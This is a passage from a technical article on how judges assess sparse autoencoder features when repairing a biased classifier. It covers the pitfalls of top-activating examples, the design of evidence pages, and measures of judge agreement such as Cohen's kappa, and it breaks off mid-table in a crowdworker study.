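Bolukbasi and colleagues also sorted the sentences along random directions, and both annotators found a pattern in 82 per cent of the resulting sets of top sentences. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the direction encodes it. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the group of similar sentences at the top of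 a given direction differs from one collection to another.

Some directions had a steadier meaning. In any one collection, about a quarter of word-neuron pairs showed a consistent trend, with the word becoming steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's value rose. Only 7.4 per cent showed a trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia sentences, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance if the trends in the two collections were unrelated.

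These results concern neurons and random directions, measured on whole sentences. Features usually separate concepts better than neurons do, so the illusion may well be weaker for them, though it has not disappeared.

### What the strongest examples leave out

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025, first released in 2024) compared ways of choosing the examples in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They showed a language model 40 passages per feature, either those that activated the feature most strongly or a sample from the whole range of activation strengths, and asked it to describe the feature. A second model then used each description to pick out the activating passages from a set containing ten passages from each tenth of the range and 100 on which the feature was inactive.

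Descriptions based on the strongest passages were more specific (they wrongly accepted fewer inactive passages) but less sensitive (they missed more activating ones, especially where the feature was weak). For one feature, the strongest passages produced a description about buffers, things that separate or protect. A sample from the whole range added words such as "buff" and "Buffy", the name of a television character. The second model classified 74 per cent of passages correctly with the narrow description and 93 per cent with the wider one. A judge who read only the top passages would have thought the feature was about protection, when it is partly about spelling.

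Sampling widely can fail too. Another feature's strongest passages were plainly about food and leftovers, and a description based on them was right 89 per cent of the time. A description based on a sample from the whole range was vague, mentioning prepositions, articles and possession, and was right 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Paulo and colleagues found that wide sampling gave better scores on average, but a judge who sees only a wide sample can miss a pattern that is obvious in the strongest passages.

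The weaker activations matter for a repair because ablation removes them as well. Write $u$ for the weights of SHIFT's logistic regression and $T$ for the number of tokens in a biography. If feature $i$ belongs to the dictionary for the layer that the classifier reads, it adds

$$(u \cdot v_i)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(x_t)$$

to the classifier's score. Only the sum of the strengths counts. Suppose a feature has strength 8 on the single word "midwife" and strength 2 on each of six pronouns. The pronouns contribute 12 to the sum and "midwife" contributes 8, yet a page of top examples would show only midwives. For features in earlier layers the formula is no more than a guide, since the layers in between transform what the feature adds.

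Stronger examples don't solve the problem. A corpus can contain only weak examples of a feature, or passages that are about something else and activate it incidentally. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, therefore trained a language model to write texts that align with a given direction as closely as possible. For 31 per cent of the 512 features they tested, the best of eight written texts activated the feature more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens. But descriptions based on the written texts matched only 38 per cent of new activating passages, against 71 per cent for descriptions based on corpus passages. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the gap to the written texts being too similar to one another. As with top-activating examples, the resulting descriptions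 are specific but too narrow.

### When the examples share a second property

A set of examples can also mislead when all of them share two properties. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe features and rewarded descriptions that led to strongly activating texts. On Neuronpedia, for example, GPT-5 had described one feature of Llama-3.1-8B as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". *SAEExplainer* tested this description with a sentence about an analyst who checks, signs and sends a report, and the feature's activation was zero on every word.

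Their own model described the feature as the word "Hates" in film titles. A sentence listing invented film titles with that word activated the feature at a strength of 12.44, more than four times the highest value Neuronpedia had stored. The mistake is understandable because "hates" is a third-person singular verb, so if the examples were mostly such titles, both descriptions would fit them equally well.

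The test clearly refutes the description about verbs, but it doesn't fully establish the one about films. He and colleagues report only one text for each description, and the text for films contains both the word and the titles. A sentence such as "She hates Mondays", which mentions no film, would help show whether the titles matter.

Accidental properties often come from the corpus. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched a sample of The Pile, a large mixed collection of English text, for features that occur together although their labels have little in common. Features for questions and answers occurred with features for software because The Pile contains many pages from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Biographical features occurred with features for lists of categories because The Pile also contains Wikipedia.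 A judge could therefore see a feature for question-and-answer layout illustrated entirely with programming problems and call it a feature for programming, especially since people tend to name topics.

Well-chosen non-activating passages can separate the two properties. Jiang and colleagues describe making a label from ten random passages on which a feature is active and ten random ones on which it isn't. In the "Hates" case, ten random inactive passages would probably have exposed the mistake, because verbs like "checks" are so common. But they would almost certainly not have shown whether the feature needs a film title, because "hates" is rare and would probably not have appeared in any of them.

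Paulo and colleagues point out that most features are active in less than 0.1 per cent of the data, so random inactive passages rarely contain the relevant word in a different context. They suggest looking for counterexamples among passages that activate features with similar directions. In a small task, editing the activating passages is simpler. Changing "she" to "he" in a sentence about a ward, and then changing the ward to a garage, tests separately whether the feature responds to the pronoun and to the setting.

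### Harmless inputs with a telling output

The texts that activate a feature may reveal nothing about its effect. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition but promotes words about war. Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest a feature for expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would have revealed alone. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs.

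A judge could miss a cue in the same way. A feature might look like a punctuation feature because it is active on the commas and small words in the last sentence of a biography, but promote "husband" and "née". The guideline doesn't cover punctuation, and a judge who saw only the inputs might record the feature as unintelligible. Marks and colleagues would then leave it in the classifier.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two methods to obtain output evidence. One needs only the feature's direction $v$ and the model's weights. It computes

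$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

where $\mathrm{LayerNorm}$ is the model's final rescaling of its activation and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the result into a score for each token. The entries of $w$ show which tokens the feature promotes and which it suppresses. The other method runs the model on 32 random passages, forces the feature to a high strength, and records which tokens' scores change most. This is slower but includes the effects of later layers.

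They then tested the descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote sentences to fit a description, and the description passed if those sentences activated the feature more than neutral sentences did. In the output test, a language model had to use the description to pick, from three sets of generated texts, the one produced while the feature was amplified. Descriptions from top examples did better on the input test and descriptions from promoted tokens did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Descriptions that combined top examples with both kinds of output evidence did better on both tests than descriptions from any one of these sources, except in cases where a more elaborate method based on top examples did best on the input test.

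Promoted tokens are informative for only some features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) counted how many features promote a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". About a quarter did in two sizes of Gemma-2. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost none did in the early layers, and more than half did in the last. The exact shares depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set partly by inspection, but the trend across layers held when they varied them. A judge can therefore learn little from an incoherent list, especially in an early layer. The nursing feature in layer 1 of Pythia-70M, which promotes "maid", "hurst" and "ctomy", fits this pattern.

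The tokens a feature promotes are more reliable evidence when they are coherent. Liu and Deng ablated 100 features with coherent tokens in each layer they tested and measured the score of the token that each feature promotes most. In 88 to 100 per cent of cases, this score changed more than when they ablated a comparable feature without coherent tokens.

Promoted tokens are also harder to use with SHIFT's classifier, because they describe a feature's effect on the next word and the classifier doesn't predict words. A feature that promotes "husband" might have almost no effect on the classifier, and one with meaningless promoted tokens might have a large effect. The closest equivalent for the classifier is the product $u \cdot v_i$ in the formula above, whose sign shows whether the feature pushes directly towards "nurse" or towards "professor".

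### How much depends on the pipeline

Some of these choices look too small to matter, such as which ten of a hundred strong examples a page happens to show. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured their influence on the scores that researchers give to descriptions. In each run, a language model described a feature from up to ten passages, and a language model then scored the description. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied one choice at a time:

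- the corpus, which was The Pile, a collection of web pages called C4, Wikipedia or computer code;
- the draw, with five random sets of ten passages from the 100 strongest;
- the model that wrote the description, with two to choose from;
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each description.

For comparison, they also tested three sparse autoencoder architectures. They computed four scores. Simulation is the correlation between the feature's actual strengths and those a model predicts from the description. Detection measures how well a model picks out activating passages, and fuzzing measures how well it recognises correctly marked tokens. Purity measures whether the feature is strongest on the passages that express the described concept. The table shows how the variance in each score divides among the five sources for Pythia-160M.

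| Score | Corpus | Draw | Describing model | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Purity | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |

These figures come from the full breakdown in the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different ones, such as 59 per cent instead of 50 for the effect of the draw on simulation. In both versions, the corpus and the draw affect the scores far more than the architecture does, although such scores are often meant to compare architectures.

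van der Ben and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a score reflects lasting differences between features. On this scale, 1 means that a feature keeps its score from draw to draw, and values near 0 mean that the score reveals almost nothing about the feature. For Pythia-160M, the values were −0.02 for simulation, −0.01 for purity, 0.18 for detection and 0.35 for fuzzing.

One feature received nearly identical descriptions in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The noise in the score came from the passages used for scoring. This is mildly reassuring for a judge who reads examples, since a different draw need not change the description. But a single score is too noisy to use in deciding which descriptions are good enough to base a verdict on.

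The study is limited as evidence about relevance because it scored descriptions, and no one judged whether any feature was relevant. The corpora were also small, at 10,000 passages of 32 tokens each. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active in the sample from The Pile, only 143 were active in ten or more passages. Scores might be steadier with a larger corpus.

### General text or the task's own data

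The main pipelines differ considerably in what they show the judge or the describing model.

| Pipeline | Activating texts | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues (Pythia) | Strongest passages from The Pile | Words promoted and suppressed |
| Paulo and colleagues | 40 passages of web text, from the top or the whole range | Output effects, in a separate experiment |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues (combined version) | Five strongest passages | Tokens promoted and suppressed |
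| Jiang and colleagues | Ten random activating passages | Ten random inactive passages |

The Pile is varied and is Pythia's training corpus, so most features appear there in some form. Web text shows ordinary usage but can miss specialised features. Paulo and colleagues found that 15 per cent of the features in a large Gemma-2 dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens of web text, compared with 1 per cent in The Pile. A judge has no examples to inspect for a feature that is never active in the corpus.

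Paulo and colleagues also report that the choice between these two corpora made little difference to typical scores. This is compatible with the later study by van der Ben and colleagues, where averages were also fairly stable. Mean detection scores for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four corpora, but the scores of individual features varied a great deal. The ten best-described features on The Pile and on C4 overlapped less than chance would predict. A judge deciding on one feature therefore has to consider the corpus, even if it may be safe to ignore when comparing whole dictionaries.

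The task's data show what the feature does on the texts the classifier reads, which may differ from its usual behaviour. Jiang and colleagues compared answers that a model had written in various tones. The feature that best distinguished the "organized" tone had a label about transitions between questions and answers in educational material. The label may have been accurate for the texts it was based on, but in these answers the feature marked a tidy style. For correlations between features in a dataset, they recommended reading both the labels and the passages from that dataset where both features are active.

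Task data contain the correlation that the judge has to look past. In SHIFT's ambiguous set, a passage with "she" is likely to come from a nurse's biography, and a passage about nursing is likely to be about a woman, so reading more of these passages doesn't help the judge separate gender from profession. General text can separate them because it includes women who repair engines and men who work on wards. A page should therefore include both sources, clearly labeled, with general text for working out what the feature encodes and task data for checking that the description holds in the biographies.

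### An invented example: "nursing" or "she"

The following feature, its texts and all its numbers are invented. Suppose that a feature in the nurse-or-professor classifier has these five strongest passages in a general corpus:

| Strength | Passage |
|---|---|
| 9.6 | She checked the drip before the ward round. |
| 9.4 | The matron said she would take the night shift. |
| 9.3 | She had trained as a nurse in Leeds. |
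| 9.1 | When the patient woke, she took his temperature. |
| 9.0 | She wheeled the medicine trolley past the beds. |

The page marks "she" as the active token each time, but the word is so ordinary that the judge may read it as just a reference to the nurse. The judge writes "nurses at work" and, following the guideline, keeps the feature.

Suppose the feature is active in 2,000 passages. The researchers sort them by activation strength, divide them into ten groups of 200, and pick one passage at random from each group.

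| Group | Strength | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | 8.7 | She changed the dressing and left the ward. |
| 2 | 6.9 | She sold the farm in the spring. |
| 3 | 6.1 | By noon she had repaired the gearbox. |
| 4 | 5.2 | The judge said she would rule on Friday. |
| 5 | 4.6 | She missed the last bus home. |
| 6 | 3.9 | My sister thinks she saw a heron. |
| 7 | 3.1 | He asked whether she played chess. |
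| 8 | 2.2 | She teaches physics at the university. |
| 9 | 1.4 | Nobody knew where she had put the key. |
| 10 (weakest) | 0.6 | If she calls, take a message. |

Only the first passage is about nursing, and all ten contain "she". If 60 of the 2,000 passages are about nursing and all 60 are in the strongest group of 200, the sample has a 30 per cent chance of including one and cannot include more. The top five passages were all about nursing because this feature activates somewhat more strongly on "she" in hospital stories.

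The feature has strength 0 on the edited sentence "He changed the dressing and left the ward" and strength 5 on "She changed the tyre and left the garage", so the judge now describes it as "the pronoun 'she'" and ablates it. With the first description, the judge would have missed this cue. If a woman professor's biography used "she" eight times, each with strength 3, the strengths would total 24, more than twice the highest single value on the original page.

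### A recommended evidence page

For a task of this size, a page might contain the following:

| Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|
| The ten strongest passages from a general corpus | Some patterns, like the one about food, are clear only at the top. |
| Forty more from the same corpus, four from each tenth of the range | Ablation removes weak activations too, and general text can separate the cue from the task. |
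| Ten random activating passages from the training texts | The feature may behave differently in the texts that the classifier reads. |
| Six edited passages, each with one property changed | Random inactive passages rarely separate two properties that occur together. |
| A field where the judge can enter a sentence and see the feature's strength | One sentence was enough to refute the label about third-person verbs. |
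| Words promoted and suppressed, with a warning if they form no clear group | The inputs may look harmless when the output carries the cue. |
| The class towards which the feature pushes, and the tokens where ablating it changes the classifier's output most | Promoted tokens concern the next word, not the classifier. |
| The name and size of each corpus, the number of activating passages, and a second random draw | The judge can see whether the description depends on a lucky sample. |

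Ten passages are too small a sample to cover the activation range. If a tenth of the activating passages show a second use of the feature, spread evenly over the range, a sample of ten has a $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent, chance of including none of them. With forty passages, the chance falls to $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5 per cent. Reading forty passages for each of the 67 features in SHIFT's Pythia experiment would take a judge four or five hours in total. That is reasonable for one important classifier but impractical for thousands of features.

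The page should leave out the size of the feature's effect on accuracy, since judges should ignore it under the guideline. It should also hide any automatic label until the judge has written a description, because a plausible label such as "third-person singular verbs" can stop the judge from looking for anything else. If the feature is active in only a few passages, the page should show this at the top.

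## Measuring agreement between judges

Two judges will disagree about some features even with a shared guideline and a good evidence page. Counting those disagreements is easier than measuring how well the judges agree, because two people who both reject most of a list will often match by chance. In SHIFT, for example, the researchers rejected most of the features.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

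Suppose two judges work separately through 67 features, as many as in SHIFT's Pythia experiment, and each marks 55 of them irrelevant. In this invented case their verdicts are as follows:

| | Second judge: irrelevant | Second judge: relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge: irrelevant | 52 | 3 | 55 |
| First judge: relevant | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 55 | 12 | 67 |

Raw agreement, $p_o$, is the share of features on which the verdicts match. Here it is 61 out of 67, or 0.91.

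Chance agreement, $p_e$, is how often the verdicts would match if each judge kept the same totals but handed out the verdicts without looking at the features:

$$p_e = \left(\tfrac{55}{67}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{12}{67}\right)^2 \approx 0.71$$

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most it could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.91 - 0.71}{1 - 0.71} \approx 0.70$$

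A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

A judge who answered "irrelevant" every time would match either of these judges on 55 of the 67 features, or 82 per cent. Chance agreement would also be 82 per cent, so kappa would be 0. In a similar example from Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, an observer who always says "No" agrees with a colleague 80 per cent of the time.

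Kappa can also subtract too much for chance agreement. In *Interrater reliability*, a guide for medical researchers, McHugh (2012) objects that the formula treats judges as if they guessed on every item, which trained judges rarely do. For example, two people who both reject a feature for "she" do not agree by luck. McHugh therefore advises researchers to calculate both raw agreement and kappa.

### How the base rate changes kappa

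Kappa depends on how common each verdict is, even when the judges are equally good. Bland gives a formula for a simple model in which a share $p$ of the items belongs to one category and each judge is right with probability $q$ on every item:

$$\kappa = \frac{p(1-p)}{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2} + p(1-p)}$$

If two judges are each right 90 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 82 per cent of features, however many of the features are irrelevant. But their kappa is 0.64 when half the features are irrelevant, 0.51 at SHIFT's rate of 55 in 67, and 0.25 when 95 per cent are irrelevant. A lower kappa on a more lopsided list of features therefore doesn't show that the judges were worse.

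*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which two veterinary ophthalmologists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88 per cent, but kappa was only 0.18 because almost all the verdicts were "yes". When the researchers altered the data so that the two verdicts were about equally common, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

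The 0.18 reflects real disagreement about which dogs to reject, not just a quirk of the formula. Kowalska and colleagues calculated agreement on each verdict separately by doubling the number of dogs to which both examiners gave that verdict and dividing by the total number of times either examiner gave it. Agreement was 94 per cent for "yes" and 22 per cent for "no". The examiners agreed on only one of the eight dogs that either of them rejected. In the invented SHIFT case, agreement is 95 per cent on "irrelevant" and 75 per cent on "relevant", so the judges are less consistent about the features that the classifier needs.

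Some researchers report an adjusted kappa, $2p_o - 1$, which sets chance agreement to 0.5 whatever the totals. It gives 0.77 for the dogs, but it would give 0.64 to the judge who always answers "irrelevant". Kowalska and colleagues recommend it only as an aid to interpreting kappa. Calculating agreement separately for each verdict is more useful here, since that judge scores zero on "relevant".

A difference between the judges' totals can also limit kappa. If one judge rejects 55 of the 67 features and the other rejects 45, they must disagree on at least ten, and kappa can't exceed 0.62. Their totals could differ like this if the judges default to different answers for features that the guideline doesn't cover.

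Readers can calculate chance agreement from the published raw agreement $p_o$ and kappa $\kappa$, using $p_e = (p_o - \kappa)/(1 - \kappa)$. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, mentions a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. These figures imply chance agreement of about 0.51, roughly what two equally common categories would produce, but the review attributes the gap between raw agreement and kappa to one dominant category.

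In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 language-model judges with people on which of two answers was better. On one benchmark, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below its raw agreement. They attribute this gap to chance agreement of about one third, but their best judge's raw agreement of 0.849 and kappa of 0.511 imply chance agreement of 0.69. Their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties. If their kappa includes those pairs, that could account for much of the gap.

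Judges can create the same problem when they answer "cannot tell" for some features. If researchers drop those features from only one figure, the two figures cover different lists of features. If they drop them from both, agreement will probably look better than it is, because the hardest features are gone.

### Graded scores and larger panels

For graded scores, such as a rating from 0 to 4 for how closely a feature relates to gender, ordinary kappa treats 3 against 4 as no better than 0 against 4. Weighted kappa takes the size of a disagreement into account:

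$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of features that the first judge scored $i$ and the second scored $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance. The weight $w_{ij}$ is usually either the distance between the scores, $|i-j|$, or its square. With squared weights, a disagreement of four points counts sixteen times as much as a disagreement of one.

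The choice of weights can change kappa substantially even when the verdicts stay the same. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) reports how two neurologists graded 149 patients on a four-point scale from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. They chose the same grade for 43 per cent of the patients. For these verdicts, ordinary kappa is 0.21, kappa with distance weights is 0.38, and kappa with squared weights is 0.52.

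Weighted kappa can also hide the disagreements that affect the repair. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* counts a feature as related to a concept if it scores 1 or higher. A disagreement between 0 and 1 therefore changes what happens to the feature, while one between 2 and 4 does not, yet squared weights treat the second as four times as serious. Researchers who use a cut-off should apply it to both judges' scores and calculate ordinary kappa on the resulting verdicts.

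Fleiss's kappa is a common choice for three or more judges. It compares the average agreement between pairs of judges with the agreement expected by chance, given how often the panel used each category. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works when some judges skip some features. Bland reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.43 for ten therapists who sorted 40 statements into three categories. The result was statistically significant ($P<0.001$), but this shows only that the therapists agreed more than they would by chance. All ten gave the same answer for only a minority of the statements.

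A single agreement score for a panel can hide one judge who disagrees with everyone. *Pitfalls in the use of kappa when interpreting agreement between multiple raters* (2014), a study of physiotherapists, found that the panel's kappa was close to the average for the pairs, but warns that it may mask extreme pairs. Five judges form only ten pairs, so it is easy to report the agreement for each one.

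### Sampling error

A kappa from a few dozen features is a rough estimate of how the judges would agree on others like them. Bland gives an approximate standard error for $n$ features:

$$SE(\kappa) = \sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n(1-p_e)^2}}$$

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of kappa.

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, the researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and obtained a kappa of 0.44 between person and model for gender. They don't give the chance agreement. If it was 0.5, raw agreement was 0.72 and the standard error is

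$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{60 \times 0.5^2}} \approx 0.12$$

The interval then runs from about 0.21 to 0.67, so we can't tell from these data whether a judge is barely better than chance or fairly good. If chance agreement was 0.71, as in the invented SHIFT case, the interval is wider, from 0.12 to 0.76. With chance agreement of 0.5, the researchers would have needed about 310 examples to narrow the interval to 0.1 on either side of the estimate.

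Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the formula assumes that the items are independent. Kowalska and colleagues explain that a dog's two eyes resemble each other, so counting them as independent cases overstates the precision. Features have the same problem, since several on SHIFT's list may respond to "she". Two judges who agree on one of these will almost certainly agree on the rest, so a list of 67 features may contain far fewer than 67 independent items.

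### Agreement on the tuning examples

A team usually revises its instructions by looking at features the judges disagree on. If it then measures agreement on the same features, the result will be too high, for two reasons.

A revision can settle one case without helping with others. Adding "Count midwives as nurses" resolves a dispute over a midwifery feature but doesn't help judges decide whether a new feature about dental hygienists is relevant.

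Chance also tends to inflate the kappa of whichever version of the instructions scores highest. Suppose the team tries ten versions, each of which would give a kappa of 0.44 on an unlimited supply of features. On 60 features, each measured kappa has a standard error of 0.12. If the errors were independent, the highest of the ten would average about 0.62, although no version is better than the others. The inflation would normally be smaller because versions tested on the same features have correlated errors.

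The researchers obtained the kappas of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession with prompts they had refined by examining disagreements on hand-labelled examples. They report no result on new examples, where agreement may be lower. A team can avoid this uncertainty by setting aside some features before writing any instructions and scoring them once, at the end. Any feature used as a worked example in the instructions counts as a tuning example.

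### Agreement is not accuracy

Kappa measures how well judges agree with each other, not how often they are right. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* uses "reliability" for agreement between judges and "validity" for agreement with a known correct answer. McHugh blurs this distinction by taking 80 per cent agreement to mean that 20 per cent of the data are wrong.

When there are only two possible verdicts, exactly one judge is wrong in each disagreement. The judges in the invented case disagreed six times, so they made at least six mistakes between them. The total could be higher, because both could be wrong about any of the 61 features on which they agree.

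To count the mistakes, someone has to know the correct verdicts. Suppose that 55 of the 67 features are truly irrelevant and carry the cue, and the other 12 are relevant. A judge is right about 90 per cent of the irrelevant features and 80 per cent of the relevant ones:

| True status | Features | Judged correctly | Mistakes | Kind of mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 55 | 49.5 | 5.5 | Missed cue |
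| Relevant | 12 | 9.6 | 2.4 | Wrong removal |

On average, this judge misses five or six cues and wrongly removes two or three useful features. Overall accuracy is 88 per cent, only six points better than answering "irrelevant" every time. However, a judge who always answers "irrelevant" makes very different mistakes, missing no cues but removing all 12 useful features. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, and it counts every feature equally, although one missed feature for "she" might affect the classifier more than the other four or five combined.

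Two judges with this accuracy who make their mistakes independently would agree on about 79 per cent of the features, with a kappa of 0.41. If they made exactly the same mistakes, their kappa would be 1, but they would be no more accurate. A high kappa is therefore good evidence of accuracy only if there is reason to think the judges don't share their mistakes.

A judge can also be consistent over time and still be biased. Norman and colleagues repeated their comparisons and also swapped the order of the two answers. One model, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 for repeating its verdicts, but it favoured one position about 69 per cent of the time, when an unbiased judge would have chosen each equally often. These judges compared answers rather than features, but asking one model five times whether a feature is irrelevant can likewise produce the same mistake five times.

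### When voting helps

If five judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{5-k} = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 \approx 0.94$$

Three judges would reach 90 per cent. Voting lowers accuracy on features that most judges are likely to get wrong. If each of five judges is right only 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right 32 per cent of the time.

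The voting rule also affects which mistakes remain. If three independent judges have the accuracies in the table above, 90 per cent on irrelevant features and 80 per cent on relevant ones, a majority vote misses between one and two irrelevant cues on average and wrongly removes about one useful feature. Ablating a feature only when all three judges reject it almost never removes a useful one, but misses about 15 irrelevant cues.

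All these gains depend on the judges being independent, and judges who read the same page are not. Five careful people who saw only the strongest passages for the invented "she" feature could all write "nurses at work". If five judges are each right 80 per cent of the time but always make the same mistakes, their majority is also right 80 per cent of the time.

In practice, judges probably share only some of their mistakes. Suppose that a tenth of the pages mislead every judge, and that each judge is independently right on 89 per cent of the rest, which again makes 80 per cent overall. The majority of five is then right on 89 per cent of all features, and adding more judges could not raise this above 90 per cent. Because the judges all agree on the misleading pages, a team that rechecks only disputed features will miss these mistakes. It should also recheck some unanimous verdicts, using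 new passages or edited sentences. Giving each judge a different random draw of passages may also help more than adding a sixth judge who sees the same page.

### What counts as good agreement

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, but they use different scales. The bands below come from Landis and Koch. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a study of blood-flow readings, applied both their scale and McHugh's stricter one. The two scales' boundaries differ by about a hundredth.

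| Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | Minimal |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | Weak |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | Moderate |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | Strong, then almost perfect above 0.90 |

Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. McHugh considers any kappa below 0.60 inadequate, while *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* describes anything above 0.4 as reasonable. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "substantial" for a kappa of 0.576 between two people who labelled features, although that value is only moderate on Landis and Koch's scale.

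Labels such as "fair" and "moderate" also don't account for the base rate or sampling error. A kappa of 0.44 with an interval from 0.21 to 0.67 could be fair, moderate or substantial. Bland argues that what counts as good agreement depends on its use. For a repair, it depends on which mistakes the team can tolerate, and a missed cue is often harder to undo than a wrong removal.

### A minimal reporting checklist

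Researchers who rely on judges' verdicts should report at least the following:

- how they chose the features, and the full table of verdicts, including "cannot tell" and conditional answers;
- raw agreement, kappa with its 95 per cent interval, and agreement on each verdict, all calculated on the same features;
- for graded scores, the weights and any cut-off, with kappa recalculated after the cut-off;
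- for three or more judges, the measure they used and the kappa for every pair;
- whether anyone used these features to write, revise or illustrate the instructions;
- whether the judges worked separately, and whether they saw the same passages;
- how many disputes were about what a feature encodes and how many were about its relevance;
- missed cues and wrong removals as separate counts, if correct verdicts are available, and how the researchers established those verdicts.

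## Using people as judges

Researchers have often asked people what a feature encodes or how easy it is to interpret, but seldom whether it is relevant to a task. Answers to the first two questions are only indirect evidence of relevance. For example, features for "she" and "RN" are equally easy to interpret, even when only one is relevant to the task. The largest collection of human judgments of relevance comes from image classification, where people judged neurons rather than dictionary features.

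### Crowdworkers and the parts of a photograph

Singla and Feizi collected the verdicts for Salient ImageNet through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They used 232 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each class, they picked the five neurons in a classifier's last hidden layer that contributed most, on average, to that class's score, which gave 1,160 class-neuron pairs.

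Workers saw two panels for each pair of class and neuron. The first showed the five images that most strongly activated the neuron, out of those the classifier had assigned to the class. Each image had a heatmap marking the region that activated the neuron and a copy altered to amplify what the neuron responds to. The second panel described the class with its names, a definition, Wikipedia links and three more photographs. The worker chose whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and gave a reason. Five workers judged each pair, and the neuron counted as spurious for the class if most of them chose "separate object" or "background".

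The workers judged each neuron's relevance by the definition of the object, and they labeled 160 neurons spurious and the other 1,000 core. Of the classes, 93 had at least one spurious neuron, and "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt" had five out of five. Spurious neurons were more common in the fourth and fifth ranks than in the top three, so five neurons per class are probably too few to find them all.

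The heatmaps made the task much easier. In their written reasons, workers used the word "highlighted" more than 1,200 times and "amplified" only 29 times, which suggests that most of them checked whether the red area was on the object. Workers couldn't make the same check on a biography, because a phrase like "labour ward" has no location on or off the nurse being described. Singla and Feizi warn that their approach might not work for cues without a location in the image, such as gender or race. Gender is the cue in Bias in Bios, so their results are weak evidence of how well crowdworkers would judge SHIFT's features.

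In a follow-up study, workers judged whether each spurious neuron kept its meaning over more images. From the 65 images in the class that activated the neuron most, they saw the five with the strongest activation and the five with the weakest, and said whether the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both sets. For 152 of the 160 neurons, most workers said the heatmaps did. This confirms that five images were usually enough to show what a neuron encodes, at least near the top of its activation range. The study didn't test whether the neurons were irrelevant to the class, and it couldn't reveal any spurious neurons among the 1,000 that workers had called core.

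Singla and Feizi released the workers' anonymised answers, but their paper reports only the majority verdicts, not how often the five workers agreed. If each worker had called 14 per cent of the neurons spurious, as the final results did, two workers would agree on 76 per cent of neurons by chance alone.

### A vote of three to two

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended the study to the other 768 classes. The 137 workers judged about 140 pairs each and found another 468 spurious neurons, which brought the total to 630 out of 5,000. The appendix shows all five answers for one pair, a neuron for the class "Alpine ibex", a wild mountain goat:

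| Answer | Confidence | Reason, in short |
|---|---|---|
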